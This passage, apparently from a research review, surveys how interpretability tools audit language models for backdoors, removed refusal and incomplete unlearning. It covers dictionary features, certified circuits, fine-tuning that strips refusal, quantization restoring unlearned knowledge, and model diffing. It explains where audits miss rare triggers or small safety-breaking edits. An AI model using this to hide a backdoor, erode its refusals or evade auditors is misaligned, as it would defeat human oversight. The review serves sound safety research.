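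Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tend to respond more to substrings and less to phrases. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write a short explanation of each feature, and kept the explanations that predicted reasonably well where the feature would fire. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. For example, one unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tro", and one stable feature responds to "no longer" and similar expressions.

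Unstable features also matter less to the model's average performance. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features from the dictionary's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features fire less often. Deleting the unstable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than deleting the stable ones.

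A backdoor trigger is often a rare, fixed string, so a feature that detects it would resemble the features that the filter drops, though the study did not test a backdoor. The percentages also come from groups of very different sizes, 6,547 stable features with good explanations and 1,020 unstable ones, so "substring" appeared in the explanations of roughly 740 stable features and 400 unstable ones. Within these two groups, a feature with "substring" in its explanation had about a 35% chance of being unstable, compared with 13% for the two groups as a whole, but it was still more likely to be stable.

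The result about importance applies even less well to backdoors, because importance was measured as an average over ordinary text. If a feature fires on one token in a million, and deleting it raises the model's prediction loss by 10 on that token, the average loss rises by only 0.00001. The feature would appear unimportant in such a test even if it determined the model's response to every triggered prompt.

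### Dictionaries trained on backdoored models

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, although it does not compare seeds. It examines Gaperon, a family of English–French language models with harmless backdoors. One sequence of three Latin-sounding words after an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and another sequence makes it continue in German.

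They trained dictionaries on a version of Gaperon with 8 billion weights. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the training text for some dictionaries and 1% for others. In each dictionary, they looked for the feature that best distinguished triggers from translation requests and ordinary text. They scored features by F1, which combines the share of a feature's firings that are on triggers with the share of triggers on which it fires, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The table gives the best and median scores in each group, for the main type of dictionary they used.

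| Trigger | Layer | Best F1, 0.02% triggered | Median F1, 0.02% triggered | Best F1, 1% triggered | Median F1, 1% triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 15 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German | 15 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 26 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| German | 26 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.11 |

With 0.02% triggered text, the best dictionary in layer 15 had an excellent detector for the French trigger, while the median dictionary had a poor one. These dictionaries differed in size, sparsity and the part of the layer they read, so the spread does not measure instability across seeds. But getting a clear feature for a rare trigger can depend on settings that an auditor would have to choose without knowing about the trigger. Raising the share of triggered text to 1% solved the problem in layer 15, but only someone who already knows the trigger can do that.

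Dictionaries trained on text with no triggers did surprisingly well in layer 15, where the best features reached 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for the German one. In layer 26, the best feature for the French trigger reached only 0.17. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also finds backdoor features without training a special dictionary. It runs a clean model and a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts, then uses a ready-made dictionary to find the features whose activity differs most. A useful feature may therefore already be in the dictionary, but both methods need triggered prompts to pick it out from thousands of others.

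A feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the response. Antoun and colleagues found features in the attention part of layer 15 that detected the French trigger perfectly, but removing or amplifying them barely changed the output. By contrast, removing a set of trigger-related features from the residual stream cut the rate of French responses to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

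Earlier work on Gaperon found that the triggers reuse the components the model normally uses to produce French and German. A stability filter might therefore keep the features for French, which is common in the training text, and drop the features that connect French to the trigger. Testing this would require training many dictionaries on Gaperon with different seeds.

### The subspace of unstable features

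A direction that doesn't reappear in a second dictionary may still be there in another form, because two dictionaries can describe the same small region of activation space with different sets of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The dictionaries still recovered a similar plane far more consistently than chance would predict.

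GPT-2's unstable features behave in a similar way. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions spanned by the unstable features of one dictionary. Those directions accounted for nearly as much of the unstable features in other dictionaries as in the original. A stable summary therefore may not have to lose what unstable features represent. An auditor could discard the individual features and still record how strongly each activation points into their shared subspace, and that measurement would hardly depend on the seed.

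Such a summary would be coarse, however, because the unstable features occupy roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions in a GPT-2 activation, by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure of effective dimension. Knowing that a change lies in that subspace rules out little, and a trigger feature might lie entirely outside it.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, these reproduced GPT-2's activations on ordinary text about as well as a standard dictionary. During that training, some features drifted towards directions that reappear less often, which they take as a sign that such directions are useful. Their measure of accuracy is again an average, so it would barely change if a dictionary lost a feature that fires only on a trigger.

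### Why circuits vary

To find a circuit, researchers usually start with pairs of prompts. For example, a model should continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb and "The books on the table" with a plural one. They run the model on the first prompt, but replace the signal along one connection with its value from the second prompt, and measure how far the preference for a singular verb falls. They repeat this for every connection, average the scores over many pairs of prompts, and keep the connections with the highest scores. GPT-2 has more than 32,000 such connections, so most studies estimate the scores from gradients instead of testing each connection.

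*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measures how much variation arises at each step of finding a circuit. In GPT-2, even exact connection scores varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. With a common gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Selecting the final circuit makes this worse, since a slight change in a score can add or remove a connection. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between circuits was 0.56 when the prompts were redrawn and 0.80 when they were rephrased. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under redrawing is above 0.8.

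Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. In one Llama model, two circuits for a task about comparing years had 28 and 10 connections but shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Yet they reproduced the model's answers about equally well, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. Keeping only the three shared connections would discard most of two explanations that work about equally well.

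Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) find in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that some of this variation is estimation error. A popular method scores a connection by moving the input gradually from one prompt of a pair to the other, averaging the gradient along the way, and multiplying that average by the total change in the connection's activation. Their alternative multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, then adds up the results. Suppose the gradient is 10 for the first half of the steps, while the activation stays constant, and 1 for the second half, while the activation rises by 1. The connection contributed 1, which is the score the alternative gives, but the popular method gives 5.5. When the prompts were redrawn, circuits found with the alternative overlapped at least as much as those found with the popular method, and often more.

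Circuits also differ between wordings of a prompt, but this variation arises because the model itself uses different connections for different wordings. Wu and colleagues found circuits for individual prompts and compared them. In GPT-2, the circuits for choosing a singular or plural verb fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Keeping only the connections that recur in every wording would therefore leave out working parts of the model. A prompt containing a backdoor trigger is another wording, and a very rare one, so the backdoor's connections would probably be among the first removed.

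Wu and colleagues also show that some apparent instability comes from how researchers score circuits. Researchers often divide the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect and measure how far the result is from 1. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the score is 20, which is very poor, even though the two effects differ by only 0.2.

### How Certified Circuits works

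*Certified Circuits* turns the preference for reproducible connections into a guarantee. The method needs a set of examples of some behaviour and any existing procedure for finding circuits. It has four steps:

1. Delete each example at random with probability $p_{\mathrm{del}}$, and find a circuit from the examples that remain.
2. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the experiments), with new random deletions each time.
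3. For each component, which may be a neuron or a connection, count the share of runs that included it in the circuit.
4. Include the component if its share is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, and exclude it if its share is reliably below $1-\tau$. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the component out of the final circuit.

The guarantee covers any combination of up to $r$ added, removed or replaced examples, where

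$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\mathrm{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\mathrm{del}} = 0.9$, the formula gives 5.67, which rounds down to a radius of 5. If someone adds five examples to the set, the random deletions in each run remove all five with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, and the run then behaves as if nobody had added them. The additions can therefore affect at most 41% of the runs. A component that had more than 95% of the votes keeps more than 54%, which is still a majority. With six additions, the guaranteed share would fall to 48%.

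The theorem as stated is slightly stronger than what its proof establishes. According to the theorem, a component certified as part of the circuit will remain certified, but the proof shows only that the majority will not flip. A component whose share fell from 96% to 60% would still have a majority but would fall below the 95% threshold, so the method would abstain and the component would drop out of the circuit.

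### Triggered prompts and edited weights

This guarantee can work against an auditor. Suppose the set contains only clean prompts, and the method has excluded a connection that only the backdoor uses. The auditor then adds five triggered prompts. The connection had less than 5% of the votes and can gain at most 41 percentage points, so it cannot win a majority, let alone enter the circuit. It might move from excluded to abstained, however, so an auditor who compares the lists of abstentions could notice a change that the circuit does not show.

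With a larger radius, the method can miss more triggered prompts. In one experiment on GPT-2, the set contained 100 prompts and the radius was 59. Someone could add 59 triggered prompts to that set, and the majority vote on every certified component would provably stay the same. A radius this large requires a deletion probability of 0.99, so each run keeps only about one of the 100 prompts.

The theorem also assumes a fixed model, so unlike some of the earlier stability theorems, it does not limit how much the summary can change when someone edits the weights. An edit could change every vote share or none of them. Like other summaries of activations, a certified circuit found from clean prompts can miss a backdoor that shows only on triggered prompts.

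### Smaller and more accurate circuits

The case for stability is that certified circuits often explain a network's behaviour better than uncertified ones. *Certified Circuits* tests this by switching off everything outside a circuit and measuring how well the circuit performs alone. In the image classifier ResNet-101, certification raised the average accuracy of circuits for 100 kinds of object from 83% to 95%, and reduced the share of the network they used from 70% to 34%. On photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, accuracy rose from 60% to 94%. In GPT-2, certified circuits kept perfect accuracy on three tasks with 38% to 75% fewer connections. In a vision transformer, however, accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points.

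Averaging over many runs accounts for only part of the improvement, since a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did worse in the image tests. But those tests overstate how well small circuits perform, because they run each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score perfectly on crocodiles. The full network scored only 7% on the photographs that fool classifiers, so some of the circuits' gain on those photographs may come from removing the competing answers.

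The components that the method leaves out are also informative. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the neurons on which the method abstained responded to hands and wrists. Leaving these out made the circuit smaller, more accurate and a better account of how the network recognises a watch. But if the network sometimes outputs "watch" because it has detected a wrist, an auditor needs to know that too. A backdoor trigger is an extreme case of such a cue, since it is unrelated to the task and appears in almost none of the examples.

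## Fine-tuning experiments that remove refusal or restore unlearned knowledge

A summary can miss a backdoor because the backdoor acts only on rare prompts, but a fine-tune that removes refusal changes the answers to harmful requests that any auditor could write. In experiments on these fine-tunes, researchers know that the behaviour has changed and can look for what changed inside the model. Unlearning experiments add cases in which knowledge seems to disappear but returns after a small change.

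### Random and directed changes to the weights

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random numbers to the weights of four open chat models and measured how often each altered model complied with harmful requests. They scaled the changes to each layer, so a strength of 0.1 means a random change one-tenth as large as the layer's own weights. The models refused about as reliably as before up to a certain strength, beyond which refusal collapsed abruptly. They call the region where refusal persists the "safety basin". General ability was highest in the original model and declined gradually as the random change grew.

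Fine-tuning quickly moves a model out of the basin. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten harmful requests with compliant answers raised its attack success rate on 520 test requests from 0.2% to 85.2%. With 100 such examples, the rate reached 95.4%. Adding 100 examples of safe behaviour to the harmful ones kept the rate at about 0.2%. These figures come from searching the answers for typical refusal phrases, a crude test that earlier work had found to agree closely with grading by GPT-4. The random changes did not reveal this weakness because, among billions of weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the path that fine-tuning takes.

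Random weight noise can also affect some behaviours and not others. Peng and colleagues added slight noise to models' weights and then tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into complying. Noise too weak to affect the refusal of plain requests often stopped the jailbreaks from working. An auditor could therefore ignore this noise when testing whether a model refuses plain requests, but not when testing jailbreaks.

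Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, found that the basin is much narrower in some directions than in others. They subtracted the weights of an unaligned model from those of its safety-trained version and called the result the alignment direction. Safety survived large moves along it but deteriorated after small moves in the direction of harmful fine-tuning, which is nearly perpendicular to it. The danger must lie in particular perpendicular directions, although the paper describes perpendicular directions in general as dangerous. Random directions are also nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction (the paper measured a cosine of about 0.008), and Peng and colleagues found random changes harmless within the basin. Penalising perpendicular changes during fine-tuning still cut the average share of harmful answers from 21.5% to 4.1% in tests where up to a fifth of the training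 data was harmful.

### Measuring an edit by its effect on refusal

The length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, so theorists often use a measure that depends on the behaviour they care about. Take $N$ harmful prompts, each with a refusal as the correct answer. For prompt $i$, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log probability that the model gives that refusal, which records how strongly each weight affects it. The Fisher information matrix and the approximate damage from an edit $\Delta\theta$ are

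$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, g_i^\top, \qquad \text{damage} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

Damage here means the average drop in the log probability of refusing. The approximation holds for small edits to a model that already refuses as intended. The eigenvectors of $F$ are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the sharpness of its direction, meaning how quickly damage grows as the weights move that way.

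Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that, under this measure, a random edit of length $\eta$ to a model with $n$ weights causes average damage of $\eta^2/(2n)$ times the sum of all the eigenvalues. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights, and refusal depends equally on ten directions and on no others. An edit along one of those ten then does 700 million times as much damage as a random edit of the same length does on average. To do equal damage, the random edit would have to be about 26,000 times as long.

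An auditor who calibrates a summary on random noise therefore misjudges which edits are small. Suppose the auditor finds that random edits of length 1 leave refusal intact, records how far they move the summary, and then ignores any smaller movement. A fine-tune can remove refusal with an edit far shorter than 1. Unless the summary is especially sensitive to the directions that matter for refusal, this edit will move it less than the random edits did, and the auditor will ignore it. Measuring edits with $F$ corrects the comparison, but only for the behaviour whose prompts were used to compute $F$.

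Springer and colleagues tested such a measure, which they call the overlap score, on two small language models and seven training sets. Under full fine-tuning, the score was generally higher for the sets that made the models more harmful, including some that looked innocent. But one innocent-looking set that made the models more harmful scored no higher than the benign ones. Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness, which is a serious limitation because so many people use it for fine-tuning.

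Their main theorem concerns training that begins by avoiding the sensitive directions altogether. If $g$ is now the gradient of the fine-tuning task and $t$ is training time, then early in training

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

The first term describes a straight path, and the second describes how the path bends as the weights move and the gradient changes. Even if $g$ has no component along the sensitive directions, the bend can have one, and the drift along them then grows with $t^2$. Damage grows with the square of the drift, so it grows at least as fast as $t^4$, and doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16. Refusal could therefore seem stable at first and then fail abruptly.

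Springer and colleagues call this failure inevitable, but that follows only if the bend points towards the sensitive directions. Computing the bend for a large model still takes too much computation, and they tested other parts of the theory. A defence that only checks whether the first training steps avoid the sensitive directions would miss this kind of drift.

### Loss of refusal after 100 benign examples

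The fine-tuning data need not contain anything harmful. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. For each model, they used the standard chat version and two versions with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and one on about 10,000. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

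| Model | Attack success before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA | MMLU before | MMLU after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, standard | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, standard | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
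| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

Guo and colleagues stress that knowledge suffered much less than refusal. They put the loss on SciQ, a set of science questions, at about 10%, based on drops of 13.5 percentage points for a Llama model trained on the task and 4.7 for a Qwen model. The contrast is clear for Qwen but weaker for Llama, because the Llama model whose attack success rate rose to 85.7% also lost 14 points on MMLU, so its fine-tuning damaged more than refusal.

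Earlier work had attributed the loss of refusals to a minority of benign examples whose gradients conflict with safety training. But when Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama on the examples with the least conflict, attack success still rose to between 53% and 71%. The result was less dramatic on StrongReject, a second set of harmful requests. The version trained on 10,000 extra safety examples refused 90% of these requests before fine-tuning and 47% afterwards. The standard model refused 45%, so fine-tuning had undone little more than the extra safety training.

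The fine-tuning used only a hundred examples, but it may still have changed the weights substantially. LoRA, which makes low-rank edits, did far less damage with the same examples. The protection weakened with more data, and after 5,000 examples the attack success rates under LoRA ranged from 9% to 59%.

Other experiments have found milder effects. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned standard versions of the same two models on 3,000 randomly chosen benign examples. Attack success rose from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama and from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen. They used a different benign dataset, a lower learning rate and different harmful requests, any of which could explain the smaller increase. Ordinary fine-tuning can clearly destroy refusal, but how often it does so in practice is less certain.

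The same experiment tested a summary that did respond to the weakening. Peng and colleagues had proposed scoring a model by its average safety over many random weight changes, on a scale from 0 to 100. This score fell from 67.7 to 52.8 for Llama and from 78.5 to 57.0 for Qwen, although both models still refused most requests. A model's reaction to random noise can show how close the model is to the edge of its basin, even though random noise is a poor measure of the size of an edit.

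### Where the change appears inside the model

Guo and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harmful requests largely intact but disrupts the late step that turns recognition into refusal. They offer three kinds of evidence, which vary in strength.

They first computed the Fisher matrix separately for each weight matrix, using 100 harmful prompts with refusals as the correct answers. Sensitivity for refusal was concentrated in a few directions. Averaged over the layers of the standard model, the sharpest direction accounted for 49% of the total over the 64 sharpest, compared with 27% for science questions. Extra safety training reduced the sharpness for refusal by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, this sharpness kept falling in the middle layers but rose by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's MLP output matrix.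 For science questions, sharpness in the same matrix rose by a factor of only 1.2.

Part of this pattern could be a by-product of the measure. The gradient of a log probability is small when the model is nearly certain of the answer and larger when it is not. If a model gives a particular first word with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that word's score is $1-p$. As $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.1, the squared gradient rises from 0.0001 to 0.81. Training a model to refuse should therefore lower the measured sharpness, and losing refusal should raise it, wherever the damage occurred. The rise may be as much an effect of lost refusal as a cause of it. This does not explain why the rise appeared only in the final layers, so its location is still somewhat informative.

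The second test measures whether the model favors refusal or compliance at each layer. At the position where the answer begins, the researchers take the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and convert it into scores for every token, as the model normally does only after its last layer. They then subtract the highest score among words typical of compliance from the highest among words typical of refusal. In the safety-trained Llama model, the refusal words scored higher in the late layers. The refusal signal survived fine-tuning, since the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliance words rose earlier and higher. This was the version with 10,000 safety examples, whose attack success rate had reached 59.6%, so its refusal behavior had broken down less than in the 85.7% case.

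Activation patching tests causes by copying activations between models. The researchers run both models on the same prompt, replace the fine-tuned model's residual stream after one layer with the safety-trained model's, and let the remaining layers run. If $m$ is the margin of refusal over compliance at the output, the effect is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{m_{\text{safety-trained}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}$$

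A value of 1 means that the patch restored the whole margin. The effect grew with depth and reached 96.9% at the last layer. Any patch at that point would give a figure close to this, because the model then only rescales the vector and converts it into token scores, so copying the vector copies nearly everything that decides the first word. The result therefore doesn't prove, as Guo and colleagues claim, that the last layer controls the switch. The smaller effect of earlier patches is more informative, because it suggests that the fine-tuned model's later layers push even a healthy activation towards compliance.

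Refusals returned quickly, as one would expect if the model still recognised harmful requests. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the model's answer with an apology, without changing the weights, lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. This is weaker evidence that the model recognised harm, because language models tend to continue an apology with a refusal either way.

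If Guo and colleagues are right, a summary of the middle layers could barely change while refusal disappears. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) describe such a summary in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*. They altered the weights of Llama 3 8B in small steps along two directions and plotted the prediction loss at each point as a surface. They then compared the curvature of the surfaces before and after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. By their measure, the surface for harmful text changed by 1.46% and the surface for general text by 20.37%.

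They conclude that the model's safety mechanisms remain largely in place. That may be true, but the measure is one minus the correlation between the two patterns of curvature, and some kinds of change don't affect a correlation. If fine-tuning made every harmful text more probable by the same amount, the whole loss surface would drop without changing shape, and the measure would be 0%. The average losses on harmful text did differ between the two models, at 8.54 and 8.09. An auditor who relied only on the 1.46% figure would miss any such shift.

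### One refusal direction, many shared directions

Before these experiments, Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction in the residual stream, the refusal direction described earlier, mediates refusal. The result suggests an appealingly simple summary for auditors, who could track only this direction.

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a small set of directions in the weights that affects only safety. They subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and took the main directions of the difference in each matrix. Then they fine-tuned the aligned model on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along those main directions. This preserved more of the harm than keeping an equal amount of the change along random directions, but it also preserved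 more of the improvement in maths. When a fifth of the training examples were harmful, removing the main directions from the weight change reduced the harm and the improvement together.

They also compared the weight changes with one another. In five models from the Llama and Qwen families, the changes from harmful fine-tuning never overlapped most with those from safety training. That overlap should have been the largest if both kinds of training acted on a dedicated set of safety directions. In several comparisons, the greatest overlap was between harmful fine-tuning and maths training. Similarly, in the activations, two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently share more directions with each other than with maths prompts.

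This is compatible with the low-rank sensitivity that Guo and colleagues measured, because refusal can depend on only a few directions even if those directions also matter for maths. There could also still be a refusal direction. Ponkshe and colleagues compared only the directions that account for most of the activity, and two groups of prompts can share nearly all of these while their averages differ slightly along another direction. A simple classifier could use that direction to separate the groups perfectly, much as the quiet neuron in the earlier CKA example could determine every refusal.

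The main problem the shared directions create for an auditor is false positives. An alarm triggered by any large movement along the main directions of safety training would catch many harmful fine-tunes, but it would also flag harmless fine-tuning on arithmetic.

### Suppressed knowledge and lost knowledge

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* classifies the results of unlearning by whether brief retraining restores the knowledge and whether unlearning also damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep. The aim is permanent forgetting that leaves everything else intact. Accuracy measured right after unlearning doesn't show whether retraining would restore the knowledge, so the study adds three kinds of internal measurement.

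Two of the measures are CKA and Fisher information, which here means the average squared gradient for each weight. The third is based on principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The researchers compare each layer's main direction before and after unlearning. They also measure how far the activations shift in the plane of the original model's top two directions, and average this shift over all layers to get a single distance.

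Six methods for handling a single request to forget some material reduced the accuracy of Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, on that material. CKA and the similarity of the main directions stayed close to 1 in every layer, and the Fisher values shifted only mildly. One round of retraining on the material then restored much of the lost accuracy. For two of the methods, accuracy returned to about 77%, compared with 78.9% originally.

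A series of 100 requests gave more varied results. The table shows three strengths of one method, which trains the model to predict the material badly.

| Strength of unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Distance after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | Distance after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% | 2.1 |
| Medium | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% | 1.4 |
| High | about 0% | 133.2 | 2.1% | 104.6 |

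Accuracy collapsed at low, medium and high strength, so a developer who checked only accuracy might count all three as successes. Even before retraining, the distance distinguishes the high-strength case, the only one in which the knowledge did not return. CKA and Fisher information are consistent with this, since both recovered after retraining at low and medium strength, while at high strength CKA stayed low and the Fisher values remained shifted.

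When a model's answers change but its activations hardly do, the knowledge is probably still there, so a summary that hardly changes can itself be a warning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* explains this mismatch the same way Guo and colleagues explain lost refusal. A small change near the output can ruin the answers while earlier layers still represent the material.

A large movement is harder to interpret. At high strength, the model also lost almost all its accuracy on material it was meant to keep, so the distance of 133.2 reflects broad damage to the model rather than a clean deletion. There is also no universal threshold for the distance. In another experiment, a more selective method produced a distance of 11.8, and retraining raised accuracy only from 37.8% to 46.9%. The medium setting in the table had almost the same distance, but the model recovered completely. However, that model was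 retrained on the forgotten material itself, while the selective method's model was retrained on other data, which restores knowledge more slowly. The distance predicts recovery only when the retraining method is fixed.

A better reference is a model trained from the start without the material, but training one is too expensive for a large language model. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) compared image classifiers that had unlearned 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with a network retrained without those classes. The better unlearning methods came close to the retrained network in accuracy, but every unlearned network was more similar to the original than to the retrained one as measured by CKA.

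### Rounding that restores unlearned knowledge

Unlearned knowledge can return even without retraining. Engineers often save memory by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values, so that it takes fewer bits to store. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to also preserve general ability. On average, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

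*QUAIL* (2026) gives the usual explanation. With $N$ bits, rounding divides the range of the weights into $2^N$ steps of width $\Delta$ and computes

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w - w_{\min}}{\Delta}\right) + w_{\min}$$

Suppose a layer's weights range from −0.8 to 0.8, and unlearning has moved one of them from 0.312 to 0.318. With 4 bits there are 16 steps of 0.1, so both values round to 0.3 and the edit is lost. With 8 bits there are 256 steps of 0.00625, so the values round to 0.3125 and 0.31875 and stay distinct. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) makes the same comparison and concludes that 8-bit rounding can often retain the small changes that unlearning makes, while 4-bit rounding masks them.

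A change of 0.006 survives 4-bit rounding only if the weight starts close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, about 6% of them cross one at 4 bits, compared with 96% at 8 bits. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) measures this share in real models and raises it by concentrating the unlearning in a few layers, so that each weight there moves further.

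The explanation is incomplete, because each weight that does cross a boundary jumps by a whole step. In the example, 6% of the weights move by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.006. Rounding has replaced a small, even edit with a sparse, erratic one of the same average size. Unlearning edits are often much smaller than this, and then so few weights cross a boundary that random variation can outweigh the average change. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) adds that unlearning often works only within a narrow region around the new weights, so almost any small displacement, including rounding, can bring the forgotten behaviour back. This makes unlearning more fragile than refusal, which the safety basin protects against moderate random changes.

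People usually want a summary to tolerate rounding. In the example, rounding can move a weight by up to 0.05, about eight times as far as unlearning did. A summary guaranteed to tolerate every change of that size must also tolerate the complete reversal of the unlearning. An auditor checking whether the knowledge is gone therefore has to examine the rounded model that people will use, since the full-precision version may behave differently.

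Rounding does not undo every kind of unlearning. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) applied 4-bit rounding to models after six existing unlearning methods. With four of the methods, the models regained some of the targeted knowledge. With a fifth they regained none, but the 2024 study had found that this method succeeds only by destroying the model's general ability. The sixth method pushes the model's activations on the material towards random targets, and all four measures of remembered knowledge fell further after rounding. Knowledge can also remain in a model when rounding does not restore it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, rounding did not restore models whose accuracy had collapsed after many unlearning requests, but brief retraining brought the knowledge back in the milder cases.

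## Comparing a model's activations and outputs before and after fine-tuning

The experiments on refusal and unlearning started from a known change in behaviour. An auditor who receives a fine-tuned model often doesn't know what has changed, but may have the base model to compare it with. Researchers call such comparisons model diffing. The auditor runs both models on the same texts, subtracts one model's activations or outputs from the other's, and looks for a pattern in the differences. Subtraction removes what the models have in common, but the differences still vary from text to text, so auditors usually average them to reduce that variation.

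### What an average reveals and what it hides

Suppose fine-tuning shifts a model's activations along some direction by 0.1 on every text, plus noise that varies across texts with a standard deviation of 1. The shift is too small to detect in a single text, but the average difference over 10,000 texts has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so the shift is ten standard errors above zero. Averaging reduces the noise from the sample of inputs without reducing the shift, which makes the average both more stable and more sensitive to the shift.

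More generally, if a shift of size $s$ occurs in a share $p$ of the texts, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then over $N$ texts the average moves by

$$z = \frac{p\,s\,\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}$$

standard errors. For a backdoor that affects only triggered prompts, $p$ is the share of texts that contain the trigger. If none of them do, the backdoor contributes nothing to the average, however large its effect. If one text in 10,000 contains it and the shift there is 1, the average moves by 0.0001, a hundredth of a standard error. The auditor would need ten billion texts to reach ten standard errors.

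Looking at individual texts can work better than averaging when the shift is rare but large. A shift of ten standard deviations in one text out of 10,000 moves the average by only a tenth of a standard error, but it makes that text a clear outlier. Neither method can detect a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the sample, unless fine-tuning also changed the model's activations or outputs on ordinary text.

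### The Activation Difference Lens

Some fine-tunes do leave such a trace. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied models fine-tuned on a single narrow subject. They took the residual stream at the middle layer and computed

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\mathrm{ft}}_{j}(x_i) - h^{\mathrm{base}}_{j}(x_i)\right)$$

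for each of the first five token positions $j$, using $N = 10{,}000$ texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tune. This gives five vectors, which they interpreted in two ways. They call the whole procedure the Activation Difference Lens.

One way to interpret a vector is to turn it into words. The logit lens does this by converting the vector into token scores, as Guo and colleagues did with the residual stream after each layer. Patchscope, which worked better, uses a prompt in which several tokens are each followed by an arrow and a copy of themselves. It inserts the vector at the end and records which token the model predicts next. The pattern encourages the model to name whatever the vector represents. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the likeliest tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". A language model that was given the training subject judged how many of the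 top 20 tokens were relevant to it. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% were, depending on the fine-tuned model and the type of fine-tune.

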